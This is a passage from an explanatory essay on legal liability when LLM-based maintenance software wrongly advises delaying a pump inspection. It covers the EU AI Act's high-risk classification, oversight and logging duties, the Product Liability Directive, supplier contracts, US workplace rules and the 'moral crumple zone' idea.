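The last two rows describe the same software. Its supplier may not know that a customer has stopped inspecting pumps, so the customer should tell the supplier when it buys the software or changes its inspection schedule. If a company turns a system sold for other purposes into a high-risk one, Article 25 of the Act can make that company the "provider", with the duties that normally fall on the supplier.

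The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It excludes predictive maintenance of roads partly because the infrastructure can function without it, although under recital 55 that is true of every safety component. It includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button, because bridge managers can do without it. It treats software that looks for anomalies in the electricity grid as high-risk if the software supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies to "enrich the decision-making process".

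In another example, the Commission excludes software that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, noting that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning doesn't address outages that the software misses, for which operators may be unprepared if they have come to rely on the warnings. In the pump accident, the harm also came from a warning that nobody received.

The final guidelines don't seem to have appeared yet, and the draft predates the July amendments. Even the final text won't be binding. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

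AI built into a regulated product can also be classed as high-risk under a separate provision. For machinery, the July amendments moved most of these rules into machinery law, under which the Commission must write requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. This matters mainly to a manufacturer that builds AI into a new machine as a safety component, and less to a plant that buys software to read an old pump's records.

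### Human approval and the exemptions in Article 6(3)

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having an engineer approve the software's advice does not keep the software out of the high-risk class. Classification depends on the software's intended purpose, which a person's involvement doesn't change. This principle is hard to reconcile with the grid example, where the human check seems to help take the software out of scope.

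Human involvement can matter under Article 6(3), which exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting work orders by machine.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of an inspection report.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
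- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as collecting a pump's vibration history.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. A supplier that does use it must document its reasons and register the system.

Collecting the pump's records could well be a preparatory task. Recommending a six-week delay is harder to call preparatory, because the recommendation is most of the assessment. McCann FitzGerald also expects the exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a waterworks does more than a narrow or supportive task.

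Splitting the work among several agents doesn't secure an exemption either. An agent that only fetches readings might be exempt by itself. But if it is linked to one agent that forecasts wear and another that drafts the order, the draft guidelines treat all three as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

### The duties on oversight and logs

If the waterworks' adviser is high-risk, Article 14 requires its supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Employers must also tell affected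 workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A planner who has two hours to check sixty drafts may have all the required training and still be unable to review most of them. A regulator could argue that the company failed to provide the necessary support, but the company could reasonably argue that it had named a qualified person and given that person the power to refuse.

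Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation. The supplier and the company using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. In the pump accident, the injury happens three weeks after the advice, so the logs should still exist. But a worker normally has three years to bring a product liability claim, so a company that deletes its logs after six months could destroy the best evidence of what the engineer saw.

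The logs might not include a copy of the approval screen or the exact text of the advice. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require either, so the company would have to choose to store them.

Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the limits are lower for smaller companies), but the injured worker doesn't receive this money.

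### The dates after the 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties would apply if the pump failed today. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were lacking. By late October, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

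If a supplier puts an advisory system on the market before the high-risk rules take effect, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The relevant date is when the first unit went on the market, so the supplier could keep selling the same version to new customers. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, which could affect publicly run waterworks.

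It is unclear how long this would protect software built on a language model, because suppliers often replace the underlying model, sometimes several times a year. If a new model counts as a significant change, most such software would lose its protection quickly. Otherwise, a product from 2027 could behave quite differently in 2030 and still be outside the rules.

Like any company that uses AI, the factory must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of it, whether or not its software is high-risk. Since the July amendments, companies no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of knowledge.

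### The claim against the software supplier

The worker's best route to compensation from the supplier is probably the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). The worker would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

The EU Product Liability Directive covers software, whether a company installs it or uses it over the internet. The chart *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* refers to damage to "natural persons", which includes an employee hurt at work, so the chart's description of liability for damage to consumers is too narrow.

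The supplier could argue that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the faulty advice was a service unrelated to the printed paper.

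That argument is weaker for maintenance software because its purpose is to give sound recommendations, while a newspaper still works as a newspaper if its advice is wrong. The directive's introduction also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. But the distinction between such software and a newspaper isn't completely clear, since a search tool that correctly displayed an outdated manual would be closer to the newspaper.

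The worker would then have to show a defect. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One bad recommendation may not be enough, since nobody expects an adviser to be right every time. It would help the worker if the software regularly left out rising trends, or if the supplier knew about this and didn't warn customers. A notice that engineers must verify all advice wouldn't necessarily protect the supplier, because courts also have to consider how people can be expected to use a product, and experiments suggest that people often follow wrong advice.

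The supplier and the operating company would hold most of the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For the pump, that could include test results, logs and earlier complaints. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary.

Article 10 then lets the court presume a defect in several situations:

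- The supplier fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for an "obvious malfunction" fits the pump case poorly, since an engineer looked at the advice and saw nothing wrong with it. The presumption for complex cases is more promising for the worker, and it can also cover the link between the defect and the injury. The worker still has to show that a defect is likely, so a single unexplained recommendation might not be enough here either.

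If the software was defective, the engineer's approval doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the worker. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage is not in itself a reason to reduce the supplier's liability. The supplier could still deny that the defect caused the injury, for example if the engineer had seen the trend and approved the delay anyway. It might also try to recover some of the money from the operating company, where national law and their contract allow it.

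The company can't claim its own €900,000 loss under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used only for business.

| Loss in the accident | Covered by the directive |
|---|---|
| The worker's medical costs and lost earnings | Yes |
| The worker's own phone, also used privately | Yes |
| The pump and its coupling | No, the company uses them only for business |
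| Lost production | No |

The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. A substantial update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules.

Member states also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, the worker couldn't rely on the directive itself against a private supplier. Courts there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that may not give the worker a new right to disclosure.

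### The model's maker and the contracts

The language model can count as a component of the maintenance software. If a defect in the model made the software defective, the model's maker is liable to the worker alongside the software's supplier, and the worker can claim the full €200,000 from either. The maker has a defence if the defect came from the supplier's design or instructions. In the pump accident, if the model received the whole vibration history but failed to use it, that would suggest that the defect was the maker's. If the supplier's code had removed the history before the model received it, as the evidence packet in Condition Insight could in principle do, the maker would have a good defence.

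It would also be hard to prove a general-purpose model defective from poor advice about one pump. Its maker would probably reply that it never promised expertise in bearings. A claim against the software supplier would be easier, because the supplier chose the model for this job and could have tested it on recorded faults.

A company that builds its own advisory system from a free, open-weight model may have no supplier to hold liable. The directive doesn't cover free software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, but it treats someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The operating company could then be both employer and manufacturer, although national accident insurance rules may block an injured worker's claim against it.

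Most of the remaining liability depends on the contract. A supplier can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured worker under the directive, but it can usually limit what it owes the operating company. If the software costs €60,000 a year and the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the company recovers only €60,000 of its €900,000 loss, even if the supplier accepts full blame. The company bears the other €840,000 itself unless it is insured. Many countries won't enforce such a cap after deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, but that conduct would be hard to prove here.

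Before signing, a company could ask for a higher liability cap for injuries and equipment damage, access to logs for at least three years, and notice when the supplier changes the model. For high-risk systems, the AI Act already requires the software supplier and the model's maker to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier needs. The July amendments added fines for breaching this duty. A related duty requires a provider to help whoever turns its system into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly stated that the system must not become one.

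### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims in which the victim must prove that someone was at fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

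Its withdrawal makes little difference to the pump accident, because the proposal's introduction excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person made the decision. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. That is true of the engineer's click, but it doesn't help much to explain why the software recommended the delay. National fault rules still apply to that question, and they differ from country to country.

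### Employers' duties in the United States

US workplace law also puts the duty on the employer, but it has more specific maintenance rules for some plants. The process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals and covers their pumps, among other equipment. Employers must inspect this equipment as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice require, and record who did each inspection and what they found. If equipment is outside its acceptable limits, they must correct the problem before further use, or in a safe and timely manner while taking steps to keep the operation safe. A vibration reading above the plant's limit could trigger this rule, and following the software's advice to wait would not by itself count as such a step. The standard covers the cooling-water pump only if it is part of a covered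 process. Otherwise, employers still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. An injured worker would usually receive workers' compensation, which generally bars a lawsuit against the employer. The worker could still sue the software supplier under state law, though courts do not always agree that software is a product.

### The moral crumple zone

These rules make it fairly unlikely that the engineer would pay for the accident, but the engineer could still get most of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote that when a complex automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame, even if they had little control over it. She compared this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person absorbs the blame and the technology and the companies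 behind it are protected.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators made mistakes and received much of the early blame, but the official inquiry also criticised their training and the control room's design. The engineer at the pump is in a similar position if the approval screen showed "greased, ok" and left out the trend.

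A more recent case shows how courts may treat the person who supervises a machine. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against driver inattention, a predictable problem in a job that consists mostly of watching.

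Responsibility can be divided between the user and the manufacturer. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash to a driver who had looked away from the road while using Tesla's Autopilot, and 33% to Tesla. In both cases, the driver had seconds to react. An engineer who approves a six-week delay has more time to check the advice, which weakens the comparison unless the queue of drafts takes up that time.

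The main reply to Elish's worry is that someone has to be responsible, and naming the decision-maker makes clear who. Without a name, the engineer could blame the software, the supplier could blame the model, and the model's maker could blame the way the supplier used it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in 2004 of such a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because nobody can fully predict what they will do. Putting a name on the work order may also make the engineer more careful, and it means colleagues know whom to ask before the pump fails.

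This is a good argument for recording who approved the delay, but a signature doesn't show how much control that person had. An engineer who had ten minutes, the full vibration trend and a supervisor who accepted refusals is far more responsible for the result than one who had forty seconds, a one-line recommendation and a manager who complained about every delay. The maintenance system would record both approvals in the same way, as a name.

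An investigator could distinguish a careless engineer from one under pressure from the company if the company also recorded what was on the screen, how many drafts were waiting and how often managers overruled a refusal. A log that shows only a forty-second approval makes the engineer look careless. If it also shows thirty other drafts in the queue that afternoon, it becomes evidence against the company that set the workload. The operating company usually decides what the maintenance system records, so the engineer has good reason to ask, before any accident, that these details be included.
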